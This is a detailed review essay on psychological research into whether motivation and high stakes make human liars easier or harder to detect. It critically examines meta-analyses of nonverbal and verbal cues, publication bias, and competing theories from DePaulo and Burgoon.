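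Matsumoto and Wilson make a better argument when they turn to what the meta-analysis left out. In most of the studies, they write, experimenters told people with no motive of their own to lie about something that carried no reward or punishment. Some participants were alone, trying to suppress a feeling or hide pain. Very few talked to somebody who they believed would judge their honesty and act on the judgment. Matsumoto and Wilson would therefore limit the conclusion about faint nonverbal cues to lies with low stakes, and to behaviours that researchers examined one at a time. (Both work for Humintell, a company that sells training in reading nonverbal behaviour, so they have an interest in the answer.)

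Laboratory incentives raise the stakes only modestly, so the increase from 0.08 to 0.12 might be larger if the stakes were higher. But studies with such mild incentives can't show whether nonverbal cues are weak or strong in a murder inquiry, so the meta-analysis doesn't prove that high stakes expose liars.

The meta-analysis's largest gap is in its coverage of facial expressions. According to Matsumoto and Wilson, its facial measures were mostly behaviours such as lowering the brow or stretching the lips, and DePaulo and colleagues did not analyse whether expressions of particular emotions distinguished liars from truth tellers. At the time, no one had published a peer-reviewed test of microexpressions, the very brief facial expressions that some psychologists regard as signs of concealed emotion. The meta-analysis therefore barely tests Ekman's claim that fragments of fear show on liars'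 faces despite their efforts to hide it, but it does count against the looser claim that motivated liars behave very differently from truth tellers.

### Does identity matter more than money?

DePaulo and colleagues next divided the studies with incentives by type of incentive. When the incentive was identity-relevant, liars had higher-pitched voices than truth tellers (d = 0.67, from three estimates), took longer to begin their answers (d = 0.36), and had more silent pauses (d = 0.38). When the incentive was instrumental, usually money, no cue differed reliably between liars and truth tellers.

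The effects for response delay and silent pauses are among the largest in the analysis, and they fit the theory well. A longer delay before answering could reflect planning, and silent pauses could give a speaker time to consider what to say next. The silences are consistent with the finding that motivated liars say "um" less often, because a careful speaker may stop talking while she thinks. With the best cut-off, someone judging by delay or silence alone would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the typical cue.

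The evidence that identity is crucial is much weaker. An effect may be reliable in one group of studies and not in another only because the two estimates differ in precision, as with tension. The figures for pitch even suggest that the kind of incentive mattered little. The six samples with any incentive averaged 0.59, and the three with identity-relevant incentives, which should be among them, averaged 0.67. If all six counted equally, the other three averaged about 0.51. Their average could be low enough to show that pitch depended mainly on identity only if they carried very little weight in the overall figure.

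Because there are only three samples, they may also share some other feature by chance, such as a similar script or similar things to lie about. A reader of the averages would then attribute that feature's effects to the identity-relevant incentive.

The incentives also differ in whom they motivate. Telling people that skilled liars have successful careers gives them a reason to care about their lies but not about their truthful answers, which don't test their skill at lying. Offering ten dollars to anyone the listener believes gives liars and truth tellers the same reason to try. The career claim might therefore widen the gap between lies and truths because it puts pressure only on the lies, rather than because it involves the speaker's self-image.

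A researcher could separate the two explanations by telling speakers that people who come across as honest do well in their careers. That incentive is just as relevant to identity, but it applies to telling the truth as well as to lying. If the cues stayed strong, that would support the identity theory, and if they weakened, the earlier effect would have come from motivating only the liars.

In police interviews, innocent and guilty suspects both want the detective to believe them, so cues that appear only when the liar is under pressure and the truth teller is not would be of little use.

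### Lies about transgressions

Tension was a much better cue in studies of transgressions. Liars hiding something they had done wrong were 0.51 standard deviations more tense than truth tellers, compared with 0.09 when the lies concerned other matters, such as opinions or feelings. Judging by tension alone, with the best cut-off, would give about 60% accuracy in the studies of transgressions and about 52% in the others.

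This may not be an effect of stakes, even though people usually have more to lose from a lie about cheating than from a lie about liking a film. DePaulo and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in the comparison. In the studies of transgressions, only the people who had committed the transgression lied, and those who told the truth had done nothing wrong. The liars might have been tense because they were lying, or because they had cheated or stolen and somebody was asking about it.

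Suppose that stealing raises a person's tension by 0.4 standard deviations when someone mentions the theft, whether or not she admits it, and that lying about it adds another 0.1. An experimenter who compared lying thieves with honest innocent people would find a difference of 0.5, almost exactly what the meta-analysis reports. But thieves who denied the theft would differ from thieves who confessed by only 0.1, so a detective who took tension as a sign of lying would disbelieve thieves who confessed almost as often as thieves who lied.

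Separating the effects of lying from those of guilt would require two more groups: guilty people who confess and innocent people who lie. Both exist outside the laboratory. Innocent people, for example, sometimes lie to protect a friend or hide an embarrassing alibi. If guilty people were equally tense whether they confessed or lied, the extra tension would be a sign of guilt rather than deception.

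An investigator who wants to know who took the money may not care whether a suspect's tension comes from guilt or from lying, since both are equally useful to her. But she still has to deal with innocent suspects who are tense because she suspects them. Matsumoto and Wilson describe two mock-crime experiments by Matsumoto and Hwang, from 2018 and 2020, in which both truth tellers and liars reported heightened emotions. The two groups differed in how much their emotions rose in the 2020 experiment, but not in the 2018 one.

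Matsumoto and Wilson argue that stress cannot explain a difference in behaviour between liars and truth tellers if both groups feel it. That is true only if they feel it equally, and the 2020 experiment shows that they may not. Matsumoto and Wilson also recommend having each person answer some questions truthfully and others with lies, so that each speaker is compared with himself. This controls for how nervous a person generally is, but not for the topic of the question. A thief who lies about the theft and tells the truth about his address might be tense when discussing the theft even if he told the truth about it.

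The transgression results are therefore suggestive at most about motivation. DePaulo and colleagues also drew them from the same collection of studies as the comparison of incentives, so treating the two as separate confirmations may count some speakers twice.

### The missing test of words

DePaulo and colleagues could examine only one of the two predictions of the motivational impairment hypothesis. They could not test the other, that motivated liars choose better words, because almost every cue in what people say had too few estimates to compare studies that offered an incentive with those that did not. Their meta-analysis therefore added nothing to the 1983 experiment's evidence on this prediction.

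This gap was unfortunate because content provided some of the better cues in the collection. Liars' accounts, for example, contained fewer details than truth tellers' accounts (d = −0.30), a difference three times the size of the median effect. Under the motivational impairment hypothesis, a strong incentive should bring that figure closer to zero because liars would invent more details. Under Ekman's account, the figure might reach −0.5 because a frightened liar who becomes evasive would give even fewer details. A moderately large set of studies could distinguish between the two predictions.

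The fluency results offer a small hint about why motivated lies were more convincing in transcript in the 1983 experiment. The transcripts were word for word, so judges could presumably see repeated words and abandoned sentences, which motivated liars in the meta-analysis produced slightly less often. The motivated lies may have read better because they had fewer of these stumbles, even if the stories were no better. An experimenter could test this by having one group of judges read the original transcripts and another read versions with the stumbles edited out.

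## Later meta-analyses and the risk of inflated estimates

The 2003 comparison of speakers with and without an incentive used as few as six samples per group, so other researchers needed to check it. Sporer and Schwandt, of the University of Giessen, published two further meta-analyses. *Paraverbal indicators of deception* (2006) covered pitch, pauses, speech errors and other features of how people speak. A companion analysis in 2007 covered movement, gaze and facial behaviour.

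In the 2006 analysis, most effects varied from study to study more than chance would produce, and many depended on how motivated the speakers were. But they also depended on what the lies were about, whether speakers had time to prepare, whether the experimenter had sanctioned the lie, how the experiment was designed, and how researchers measured the behaviour. With so many comparisons, a few are likely to be significant by chance. Studies that differ in motivation often differ in the other five respects too, so a single difference between studies may appear as an effect of several factors.

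### Where the results agree

Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, compared the overall results with those from 2003 and from a 1981 meta-analysis by Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal. The table shows some of these results as absolute values, which don't indicate whether liars showed more or less of the behaviour. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Cue | 1981 | 2003 | 2006 and 2007 |
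|---|---|---|---|
| Voice pitch | 2.26* | 0.21* | 0.18* |
| Foot and leg movements | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13* |
| Hand movements | – | 0.00 | 0.38* |
| Response delay | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.21* |
| Head nods | – | 0.01 | 0.18* |
| Filled pauses | – | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Eye contact | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The two later figures for pitch agree closely, and a difference of either size would let an observer judge 54% of statements correctly. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide, because both teams probably averaged many of the same experiments. An overall figure also doesn't show whether pitch depends on motivation. An average of 0.18 could come from an effect of 0.18 in every study, or from no effect in the half of studies without an incentive and an effect of 0.36 in the half with one.

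In both analyses, liars moved their feet and legs slightly less than truth tellers. The effects, 0.09 and 0.13, are practically the same, although only the later one is significant. Ekman and Friesen had expected the legs to give liars away because people control them poorly. If the legs do give liars away, the cue is very weak and consists of reduced movement.

The 2003 and 2007 estimates for hand movements conflict. The 2003 estimate was zero, based on 951 speakers in 29 samples, and the 2007 estimate was 0.38, based on 308 speakers in only five. Their rough 95% intervals, −0.13 to 0.13 and 0.16 to 0.60, do not overlap, though both are too narrow because they leave out real variation between studies. Levine suggests that Sporer and Schwandt's stricter rules for including studies may explain why the later analysis had less evidence. The choice of studies changed the estimate for hand movements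 by more than an incentive changed four of the five cues that shifted reliably in the 2003 analysis. The effects of motivation on eye contact, fidgeting and speech are small enough that different inclusion rules could create or remove them.

Response delay shows the same pattern, with an estimate of 0.02 from 32 samples in 2003 and 0.21 from fewer samples in 2006. Sporer and Schwandt think that working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind, may explain their results best. A liar has to invent an answer and keep it consistent with what she has already said, so she takes longer to start speaking. This explanation doesn't involve fear, and motivation would matter only if it made her plan more carefully.

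### Sanctioned lies and high stakes

Sporer and Schwandt were right to separate sanctioning from motivation, because the two usually vary together. When an experimenter instructs someone to lie, the liar breaks no rule and can expect no punishment beyond losing a prize. To obtain unsanctioned lies, an experimenter might give people a chance to cheat on a test and then ask whether they did. Cheaters who deny it have more to lose than instructed liars, but they have also broken a rule, chosen to lie, and deceived someone who did not agree to it. If they are tenser than instructed liars, any of these differences could be the cause.

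Letting people choose whether to lie also changes who lies. If ten students cheat, six who can lie calmly might deny it, while four who know they would blush and stammer confess. The experimenter then compares six composed liars with a group of truth tellers that includes four very uncomfortable ones. Tension might look like a sign of honesty, even though all ten would have been tenser lying than confessing. Random assignment prevents this, but it requires the experimenter to tell people to lie.

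The problem is worst at the highest levels of motivation. The most strongly motivated speakers in Hartwig and Bond's collection were mostly people covering up a crime without being asked to, while speakers who were offered ten dollars were nearly always lying on instruction. Comparing the two groups therefore changes both the stakes and whether the lie was sanctioned. Separating these effects would require high-stakes lies told on instruction and freely chosen lies with almost nothing at stake.

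### How small studies can produce large cues

Pitch has the longest record of any vocal cue, and its estimated effect has declined over time. The 1981 estimate of 2.26 would have allowed an observer to judge 87% of statements correctly. The estimated effect for pupil dilation also fell, from 1.49 in 1981 to 0.39 in 2003. Levine also found that the most-studied cues tended to have the smallest effects.

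In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke argued that many of the larger effects may result from low statistical power, small numbers of estimates and publication bias. Publication bias is the tendency of journals and researchers to publish significant results and leave out the rest.

An experiment with 30 liars and 30 truth tellers estimates d with a standard error of about 0.26, so the observed d has to exceed roughly 0.5 to be significant. If the true d is 0.2, most such experiments will not find a significant difference, and those that do will overestimate it. Many of the experiments were even smaller. The 2003 samples for hand movements averaged 33 speakers.

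Now suppose that only significant results in the expected direction are published. If the cue is worthless, one experiment in 40 is published, and the published effects average about d = 0.60. If the cue has a true d of 0.2, about one in nine is published, and the average is 0.63. A meta-analyst who sees only the published results can barely distinguish a worthless cue from a weak but real one, and will think both are fairly strong.

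Averaging does not remove a bias that all the studies share, and with only a few estimates it does not remove much chance variation either. DePaulo and colleagues could combine results for 88 cues. If 88 cues unrelated to deception were each tested in three experiments of 60 speakers, the largest of the 88 averages would typically be about 0.4 by chance alone, even if researchers published everything.

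Luke explored these problems with Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates large numbers of artificial studies. Because the researcher sets the true effect, he can see how far the published average strays from it under different sample sizes and degrees of publication bias. Luke found that small samples and publication bias could greatly inflate the apparent strength of a cue. He concluded that the literature contains too little information to show whether any given cue is real or a false positive, which leaves open the possibility that some are real.

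### What this means for pitch

The estimate of 0.59 for the pitch of motivated liars may well be inflated. It comes from six samples, and Levine hesitates to trust any cue with fewer than ten, a threshold he admits is arbitrary. The estimate is also almost exactly what a worthless cue would average if each experiment had 60 speakers and journals published only the successes.

However, publication bias would have to be extreme to account for all of it. If one in five of the unsuccessful experiments were also published, the average for a worthless cue would fall from 0.60 to about 0.05. The six samples without an incentive averaged −0.02 for pitch, which is direct evidence that researchers published disappointing results for that cue. A sceptic could answer that researchers who had offered an incentive expected an effect and were more reluctant to report its absence. They could easily have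 left out a null result for pitch, since anyone with a recording can measure a dozen features of the voice and report only the three that showed an effect.

Most likely, the effect is real but smaller than 0.59. A rough way to allow for luck is to treat pitch as one of many cues, most of them weak. If the cues' true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15, half of them are stronger than 0.10 in one direction or the other. The best guess for a cue that averages 0.59 in six samples is then between 0.3 and 0.4, depending on whether the samples had about 33 or 60 speakers each. That would give an accuracy of 56% to 58%, instead of 62%. Allowing for unpublished results would lower these figures further.

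The other pitch results in the 2003 analysis support the same conclusion. Its overall figure of 0.21 came from 21 samples, including the 12 in the comparison of incentives. If all 21 counted equally, the other nine averaged only 0.11.

### Strong cues that do not repeat

Levine asked why researchers keep finding strong cues if cues are so weak. In 136 of the 144 samples that Hartwig and Bond collected in 2014, the measured cues together correlated at least 0.20 with lying. The strongest single cue in each sample had an average d of about 0.95, yet no cue with ten or more estimates in the 2003 meta-analysis had a d above 0.30.

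Levine gives the example of a 1985 experiment by deTurck and Miller, which he considers unusually realistic. They controlled for arousal unrelated to lying, and so did better than most at separating liars from truth tellers who were merely nervous. Six behaviours still distinguished liars from aroused truth tellers, with effects between 0.72 and 1.18. Two of the six, response delay and answer length, had effects of 0.02 and −0.03 in the 2003 meta-analysis, which had more than 30 samples for each.

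Part of his explanation is overfitting, in which a formula picks up chance patterns in the data. A researcher who measures ten worthless cues in 60 speakers and uses software to find the best combination can expect a correlation with lying of about 0.4. The same formula will fail in the next experiment, but a new combination fitted to the new data will do just as well, so the researcher can publish another positive result.

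Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, though. It gets worse as researchers add cues, but Hartwig and Bond found that formulas with more cues did not predict lying any better. Their corrected estimate for new statements, a correlation of 0.42 instead of 0.52, is still substantial. (Levine pairs the 0.52 with an accuracy of 67.9%, but that accuracy belongs to the corrected figure.) However, the correction applies only to new statements of the same kind, so a formula built on students discussing films might not work on employees denying a theft.

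Levine also suggests that cues are real within a given situation but change direction between situations. He and his colleagues came across this by accident in 2005, when they trained one group of judges to look for four cues with research support and another group to look for four cues without it. The judges trained on the supported cues did worse than both the other trained group and untrained judges. The researchers then measured the behaviour in their recordings and found that three of the four supported cues differed significantly between lies and truths, but in the opposite direction from what earlier research had found.

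The recordings featured only two speakers, who each told four truths and four lies. Where a cue differed between lies and truths, the difference ranged from 0.20 to 0.35, while the two speakers differed from each other by as much as 2.72. Two speakers are too few to represent people in general, but they show how easily a small sample of speakers can reverse a cue, and many of the experiments in these meta-analyses had only a few dozen speakers.

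This affects how to read the 2003 result that eye contact, fidgeting, filled pauses and speech disturbances all switched direction when speakers had an incentive. DePaulo and colleagues attributed the switch to motivation. If Levine is right, cues switch direction for many reasons specific to individual experiments, and sorting the experiments by almost any feature would show some reversals. He points out that motivation did not affect how well the cues in Hartwig and Bond's collection predicted lying. That result does not quite settle whether motivation causes the reversals, because a cue that reverses direction can predict lying just as well as before if researchers recalculate the formula for predicting lying.

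Luke and Levine also expect different results from better research. If most cues are false positives, large experiments that publish every result should find almost nothing. If cues are real but limited to particular settings, those experiments should keep finding significant but contradictory differences. The large variation between studies of pitch and nervousness fits Levine's view somewhat better, although a real moderator, such as motivation, would also produce it.

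### The case for looking elsewhere

Researchers who expect more from nonverbal behaviour often object that these meta-analyses considered cues one at a time, whereas an observer sees them together. A liar whose pitch rises while her hands go still might be recognisable even if neither change means much alone. The objection is reasonable, but overfitting is most damaging when cues are combined, so a pattern deserves confidence only once it has worked on speakers whose data were not used to find it.

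Vrij and colleagues, who accept that the known cues are faint, recommend studying nonverbal behaviour in different ways and settings. Ekman's supporters would say that the settings must involve high stakes. Levine considers this reasoning circular, because when researchers find no cues, defenders of the theory conclude that the stakes were too low, and their only evidence of low stakes is that researchers found no cues. He makes the same complaint about Vrij's own approach, which holds that interviewers must first make lying mentally harder. (Levine has a rival theory to promote, in which cues play no part in accurate lie detection.) A test with a manipulation check avoids this circularity because it shows whether the incentive worked.

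### The best current estimate

*Factors that facilitate or impair kinesic and vocalic nonverbal behaviors* (2020) comes closer to such a test. Participants committed or witnessed a mock crime, and trained interviewers questioned them face to face, by voice or by text. Motivated interviewees moved their faces and bodies more, used more filler sounds and stumbled more over their words, whether or not they were lying. Liars gestured less than truth tellers and used more filler sounds, increasingly so as the interview went on.

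These results contradict the idea that motivation makes liars stiff, since motivation made everyone livelier and lying made people stiller. They also conflict with the 2003 finding that motivated liars say "um" slightly less often than truth tellers. They suggest that honest people become more hesitant when they badly want to be believed, which the 2003 effect sizes could not show. An interviewer who treated stumbling as a sign of lying would misjudge the honest speakers who cared most about being believed. Context overshadowing predicts this pattern, though one experiment with a staged crime cannot rule out that motivation modestly widens the gap between liars and truth tellers.

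The best estimate is that motivation hardly changes the strength of a typical nonverbal cue. The increase of 0.04 found in 2003 is smaller than the differences between estimates that use different inclusion rules. Pitch is the exception, with a plausible effect of 0.3 to 0.4 among motivated speakers, or less if failed experiments went unpublished.

A preregistered experiment, in which researchers commit to their measures and analysis before collecting data, could settle the question for pitch with a fairly small sample. If an incentive really increases the effect size for pitch by 0.6, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with about 340 speakers, divided equally among four groups (lying or telling the truth, with or without an incentive). To have the same chance of detecting an increase of 0.2, the size reported for nervousness, they would need more than 3,000 speakers.

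## The rival claim that motivation makes liars better

DePaulo argued that wanting too badly to be believed spoils a liar's manner. Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher at the University of Arizona, thinks this desire more often improves it. Her reasons come from interpersonal deception theory, which she and Buller published in 1996. The theory treats a lie as one side of a conversation, in which liars watch their listeners for signs of doubt and respond to any they see by adding a detail, smiling, or redirecting the conversation with a question. The more they want to succeed, the more closely they watch and the more they adjust.

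### How a liar adapts to the listener

According to the theory, much of a liar's behaviour is deliberate. Liars decide what to tell and what to leave vague, keep their movements looking normal, and try to seem pleasant and competent. Other behaviour, such as signs of nerves, leaks out unintentionally. Burgoon therefore accepts that leakage happens but denies that it usually decides whether a lie succeeds, because a liar who senses suspicion can often repair the damage.

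Burgoon and Floyd cite several studies in support. In one, liars reported trying to look normal and hide their nervousness. They also got their partners to answer questions first, which gave them time to think and an answer to imitate. In a 1985 experiment by Greene and colleagues, liars laughed and smiled more than truth tellers, and those who had time to plan could answer with little delay. In 1995, Burgoon, Buller and Guerrero found that observers considered the most motivated liars the most successful. The liars who thought they had done best were those who cared most and those who cared least.

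Burgoon rejects two premises of the motivational impairment hypothesis. The first is that effort improves a liar's words but impairs the voice, face and body. Burgoon expects effort to help with all of them. This requires only that people control their faces well enough for trying to help, even if they control their words better. The second premise is that motivation leaves honest speakers largely unaffected. Burgoon expects much the same changes in liars and truth tellers, because an honest person who badly wants to be believed also watches the listener and adjusts.

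Much of Burgoon's evidence concerns how credible liars seem. But if motivation makes lies and truths more believable by the same amount, liars are believed more often without becoming harder to tell from honest people.

### Burgoon and Floyd's conversations

In 2000, Burgoon and Floyd tested the two theories on 64 same-sex pairs of students. (They give 64 as the total number of participants, but their statistics imply 64 pairs.) Half of the pairs were friends or acquaintances of at least six months, and half were strangers. Each pair discussed five topics from a game that encourages openness, such as the most significant person in their life or their most unpleasant job. One member of the pair, the speaker, answered the first topic honestly. Colours on the cards then showed which two of the remaining four topics the speaker should lie about, and anything from an outright lie to an evasion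 was allowed. The partner did not know about these instructions.

Burgoon and Floyd measured motivation rather than offering an incentive. They asked speakers beforehand how important it was to make their partner believe them, get on with the partner, and control their own nerves. Afterwards the speakers watched the video and rated how closely they had followed their partner's reactions, which Burgoon and Floyd treated as another sign of motivation. They also compared friends with strangers, reasoning that a speaker has more to lose if a friend catches her lying. Unlike the earlier experimenters, they checked whether motivation differed between the groups. On a scale from 0 to 10, friends rated the importance of deceiving successfully at 9.08 and strangers at 8.04 (d = 0.69).

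The partners watched one truthful and one deceptive segment of the video and rated the speaker's words and manner. Three trained coders separately rated how dominant, involved and pleasant she seemed.

Vigilant speakers gave fuller, clearer and more direct answers, with correlations of about 0.25, and seemed more involved (0.22 on one topic and 0.32 on another). They also made a better impression and, on one topic, spoke more smoothly. Speakers who cared more about the relationship seemed more pleasant. These patterns held for lies and truths taken together. However, speakers who wanted to control their nerves seemed less dominant and less pleasant whether or not they were lying. When they lied first, their partners caught the lie more easily, but in general their partners also doubted their true answers more. Burgoon and Floyd interpret this as ordinary choking under pressure.

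Burgoon and Floyd conclude that motivation mostly improves performance, but their results support this only weakly. A correlation of 0.25 means vigilance accounted for about 6% of the variation between speakers. The main analysis also included roughly 200 correlations, so chance alone would produce about ten significant ones in the predicted direction. The most direct measure of motivation, how much speakers wanted their lies to succeed, did not predict nonverbal behaviour once they combined the groups who lied first and second. Most of the favourable results come from vigilance, which may reflect social skill more than motivation, since people who are good at conversation watch their partners closely even when little depends on it.

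The experiment also could not show that liars and truth tellers respond to motivation in the same way. Each analysis of lies or truths on a given topic used 32 speakers. With groups of that size, two correlations must differ by about 0.5 to be significantly different, so liars could have responded quite differently from truth tellers without the experiment detecting it. There was also little low motivation to compare with, since even the strangers averaged 8 out of 10.

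The comparison of friends and strangers was awkward for Burgoon's side. On the first deceptive topic, strangers misjudged the speaker's truthfulness by an average of 6.4 points out of 10, and friends by only 3.0. The more motivated liars, those speaking to friends, were easier to detect, as the impairment hypothesis predicts. Burgoon and Floyd reply that these speakers' manner had not deteriorated, and that friends probably detected lies better because they knew the speaker. This is convincing, since a friend may well know who the most significant person in your life is. But it also means that the comparison could not isolate the effect of motivation, whatever the result.

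### Words without a face or voice

The partners in that experiment judged the speaker's words while watching her face and listening to her voice. A warm and lively speaker may seem to give clearer answers even if her words are no better. To find out whether motivation improves the words, researchers need judges who read them without seeing or hearing the speaker.

A transcript does this only for the judge, because the speaker still had to manage her face while she chose her words. Typed chat does it for both, but it also gives the liar advantages that a speaker lacks. Woodworth and colleagues cite research in which typed conversations lasted four to five times as long as similar spoken ones, and a writer can revise a message before sending it. Chat is therefore a good test of whether motivated people tell better lies when words are all they have, but a poorer test of whether they choose better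 words when they speak.

Woodworth and colleagues used Burgoon's topics and procedure, and told half of the speakers that skilled liars succeed in life. Some pairs talked face to face and the others by typed chat. Afterwards, partners reviewed the video or the chat and rated how truthful the speaker had been on each topic. The table shows the gap between their ratings of truths and lies, calculated from the reported statistics. The unit is the standard deviation of that gap across pairs, so the figures are not directly comparable with d.

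| Setting | Motivation to lie | Gap between truths and lies | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Low | 0.24 | No |
| Face to face | High | 0.85 | Yes |
| Typed chat | Low | 0.67 | Yes |
| Typed chat | High | 0.04 | No |

Motivation widened the gap face to face and nearly eliminated it in chat. The test of this reversal gives a p-value of about 0.04 (the paper prints it as below 0.01), so the evidence is only moderately strong. Woodworth and colleagues also measured how far each partner's rating of the speaker's truthfulness was from the speaker's own. By this measure, motivation made no reliable difference face to face, but in chat, partners of motivated speakers were about 0.97 standard deviations less accurate.

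Woodworth and colleagues called the result in chat a motivational enhancement effect. Despite the name, it is consistent with motivational impairment, because DePaulo had predicted that motivated lies would be harder to detect from words alone. The ratings fit her hypothesis better than Burgoon's, because motivated liars seem to have done worse when their partners could see and hear them. Burgoon's theory is more useful for explaining how motivated liars succeeded in chat. Everyone in the chat condition could take time and edit, but perhaps only those who cared about succeeding did.

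That explanation suggests that the effect may show only that incentives help people who would otherwise make little effort. In chat, unmotivated speakers' lies were fairly easy to detect, and easier than they were face to face. A student lying for course credit may type the first thing that occurs to her. An incentive would then improve her lies by getting her to try, but we could infer little from that about someone who is already trying hard and has far more to lose.

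The result also needs replicating. A difference of 0.97 from 35 chat pairs is much larger than most effects in this field and may well be inflated. If the true difference is half as large, a new experiment would need about 130 chat pairs to have an 80% chance of finding it. Woodworth and colleagues could not say whether the advantage came from motivation itself or from preparation time, editing or some other feature of chat. They proposed giving face-to-face speakers the same time to prepare, or showing people in the chat condition a transcript of something originally said aloud.

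### What motivated liars wrote

*On Lying and Being Lied To* (Hancock, Curry and colleagues, 2008) examined the language of these chats. It also reports figures from *See No Evil* (Hancock, Woodworth and Goorha, 2010), in which partners were right 42.6% of the time with motivated liars and 55.6% with unmotivated ones. All three papers appear to describe the same conversations, so they do not independently confirm each other.

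The accuracy rates alone do not establish that motivated liars were harder to detect, although the more finely graded ratings do point that way. The rates match 29 correct judgments out of 68 and 40 out of 72, and those totals are what 17 and 18 partners would produce by judging four topics each. (The overall rate would then be 49%, not the 53.5% given in the 2008 paper.) If these counts are right and the judgments are independent, the difference of 13 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 29, which includes zero.

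Hancock and colleagues analyzed the wording with a program that counts words by category. Liars wrote about 156 words per topic when lying and 125 when telling the truth. When lying, they also used more words about the senses, such as "see" and "touch", and more third-person pronouns. When the conversation turned to recent mistakes, one motivated liar claimed to have forgotten a shift at a library, then described the dull work of shelving books there two days a week.

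Unmotivated liars invented as much detail as motivated ones, so the detail is not evidence that motivation improved the wording of the lies. Motivation had no detectable effect on how much people wrote or how many sense words they used. The topics were personal and hard to check, so a liar could add detail without much risk, and this may better explain why the lies were longer.

Motivation did seem to affect two other kinds of word. Motivated liars used fewer words of causation, such as "because", when they lied than when they told the truth (0.86% of their text against 1.44%). Hancock and colleagues suggest that these liars were avoiding explanations that might trip them up later. Unmotivated liars showed no such difference, but tended to use more negations, such as "no" and "never", when they lied (2.61% against 1.90%).

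The change in causal words is small in absolute terms, since at the average length of these chats it means about 1.3 such words per lie and 1.8 per truth. It also falls just short of statistical significance (F = 4.03, where 4.16 is needed), though the paper reports it as significant. The change in negations falls short too. Hancock and colleagues examined eleven features of language and could test each for an effect of motivation in four ways, so chance alone would produce about two significant results.

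Partners asked about twice as many questions when unmotivated liars lied as when they told the truth (17.1 against 8.8 on the program's measure), although nobody had told the partners about the lies. With motivated liars, the figures were 13.7 and 12.8. Perhaps only careless lies made partners suspicious. But that would explain only about half of why the gap was smaller for motivated liars. The other half came from the honest topics, on which partners asked motivated speakers more questions than unmotivated ones. The incentive seems to have changed their truthful conversations too, even though it gave them a reason to care only about their lies.

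Hancock and colleagues found no significant correlation between the changes in wording and how accurately partners judged the speaker, so none of these features explains why motivated liars were harder to detect. A statistical formula classified 66.7% of the texts correctly from the liars' words, and another did equally well from the partners' words. Because the researchers chose the features and fitted the formulas on these same texts, the formulas would probably do worse on new ones.

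Liars and their partners also matched each other's language most closely when the liar was motivated. Interpersonal deception theory would predict this if motivated liars adapt more. But the correlations can't show who was following whom, and Hancock and colleagues describe their incentive as relatively weak.

### Incentives that also apply to honest people

In Burgoon's later mock-crime experiment, motivated interviewees were livelier but stumbled over their words more, whether or not they were lying. The livelier manner fits the theory, but the stumbling doesn't, because people who adapt skilfully to an interviewer should sound smoother. The part of Burgoon's argument that still holds is her claim that motivation also changes how truth tellers behave.

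The detailed statistics largely support that claim. Motivated interviewees made more of the hand gestures that accompany speech, and lying did not affect these gestures, either alone or in combination with motivation. In an exploratory analysis, however, more motivated liars shifted posture less often (a correlation of −0.41), while more motivated truth tellers shifted posture more often, at least during the opening questions (0.40). If that difference proved reliable, it would suggest that motivated liars do hold themselves stiffly.

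The text interviews should have shown whether motivation improves a liar's words. They were also less stressful, since interviewees reported the least arousal and the least effort to control their behaviour when typing. In a note to *Factors that facilitate or impair kinesic and vocalic nonverbal behaviors*, Burgoon and her co-authors respond to the objection that text is the purest test of the verbal prediction. They say that the effects of lying did not depend on the medium and their results do not support the idea that motivation helps people deceive.

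This is a notable concession from the side that expected motivation to help, but it does not quite rule out DePaulo's prediction. She expected motivation to have opposite effects face to face and in text. Averaged over motivated and unmotivated speakers, those effects could cancel out and leave lying with much the same effect in every medium. In Woodworth and colleagues' table, the average gap is about 0.55 face to face and 0.36 in chat, which hides the reversal. A test of her prediction has to check whether motivation changes the gap differently in each medium. In *Predicting Veracity From Linguistic Indicators* (2018), Burgoon tested part of this question by examining which of many linguistic signs of lying depend on motivation and medium.

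Boydell (2017), in *Truth and Deception in Informants’ Accounts of Criminal Admissions*, gave liars and truth tellers the same incentives. She studied informants, people who report that someone else admitted a crime to them. Half of her 120 students, the truth tellers, watched a video in which an actor confessed to robbing and murdering a waiter. The liars watched the same actor talk to the police without confessing, then read a short description of the confession they were supposed to have heard. A week later, an interviewer asked everyone to recount the confession. Some could earn entry to a $200 draw by giving an accurate and convincing account, some could avoid four hours of tedious research participation, and some had no incentive.

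Boydell expected incentives to widen the differences between liars and truth tellers, but she found signs that an incentive made both appear more truthful. Her result therefore supports Burgoon's original prediction better than the mock-crime experiment does. If an incentive makes every informant more convincing, it helps the dishonest ones, even if they are no harder to distinguish from the honest ones. Boydell words her conclusions cautiously, and her students faced much lower stakes than a prisoner hoping for a shorter sentence.

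### Does the verbal half of the hypothesis stand?

The claim that motivated lies are harder to detect from words alone rests mainly on two experiments, the 1983 comparison of transcripts and the 2005 chat experiment. Their agreement gives the claim some support, since one used spoken words and the other typed ones. But the 2005 experiment was small, and the researchers modelled its incentive partly on the 1983 experiment.

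The gap between lies and true answers in chat may have narrowed because the incentive gave speakers a reason to work only on their lies. When honest people have the same reason to try, as in Boydell's experiment and most police interviews, lies and truths may improve together.

The verbal half of the hypothesis is therefore plausible for people who would otherwise put little effort into their lies, but unproven for others. Nobody has convincingly shown which features of liars' wording improve. Richer detail is the most obvious candidate, but it did not depend on motivation in the chats. The small changes in causal words and negations were not clearly related to whether partners detected the lies.

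## Whether strongly motivated lies are easier to detect

People judging whether someone is lying can use everything they see and hear, so measurements of single cues do not show how well they detect lies. Researchers can test detection better by asking people which statements are lies, or by measuring several cues and fitting a formula that combines them. If higher stakes make lies easier to detect, both people and formulas should be more accurate when speakers have more to lose.

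### How accurate human judges are

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents on how well people judge the honesty of strangers. The 24,483 judges received no training and no aids such as a polygraph. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 speakers, who each talked for a little under a minute. On average, 54% of judgments were correct. Judges believed 61% of the truths but recognised only 47% of the lies.

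Judges' accuracy varied little from study to study. After allowing for chance differences between groups of judges, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true average accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points across studies. Accuracy was almost the same in unpublished studies as in published ones (53.8% against 53.2%), so publication bias probably affects these results much less than it affects findings on single cues.

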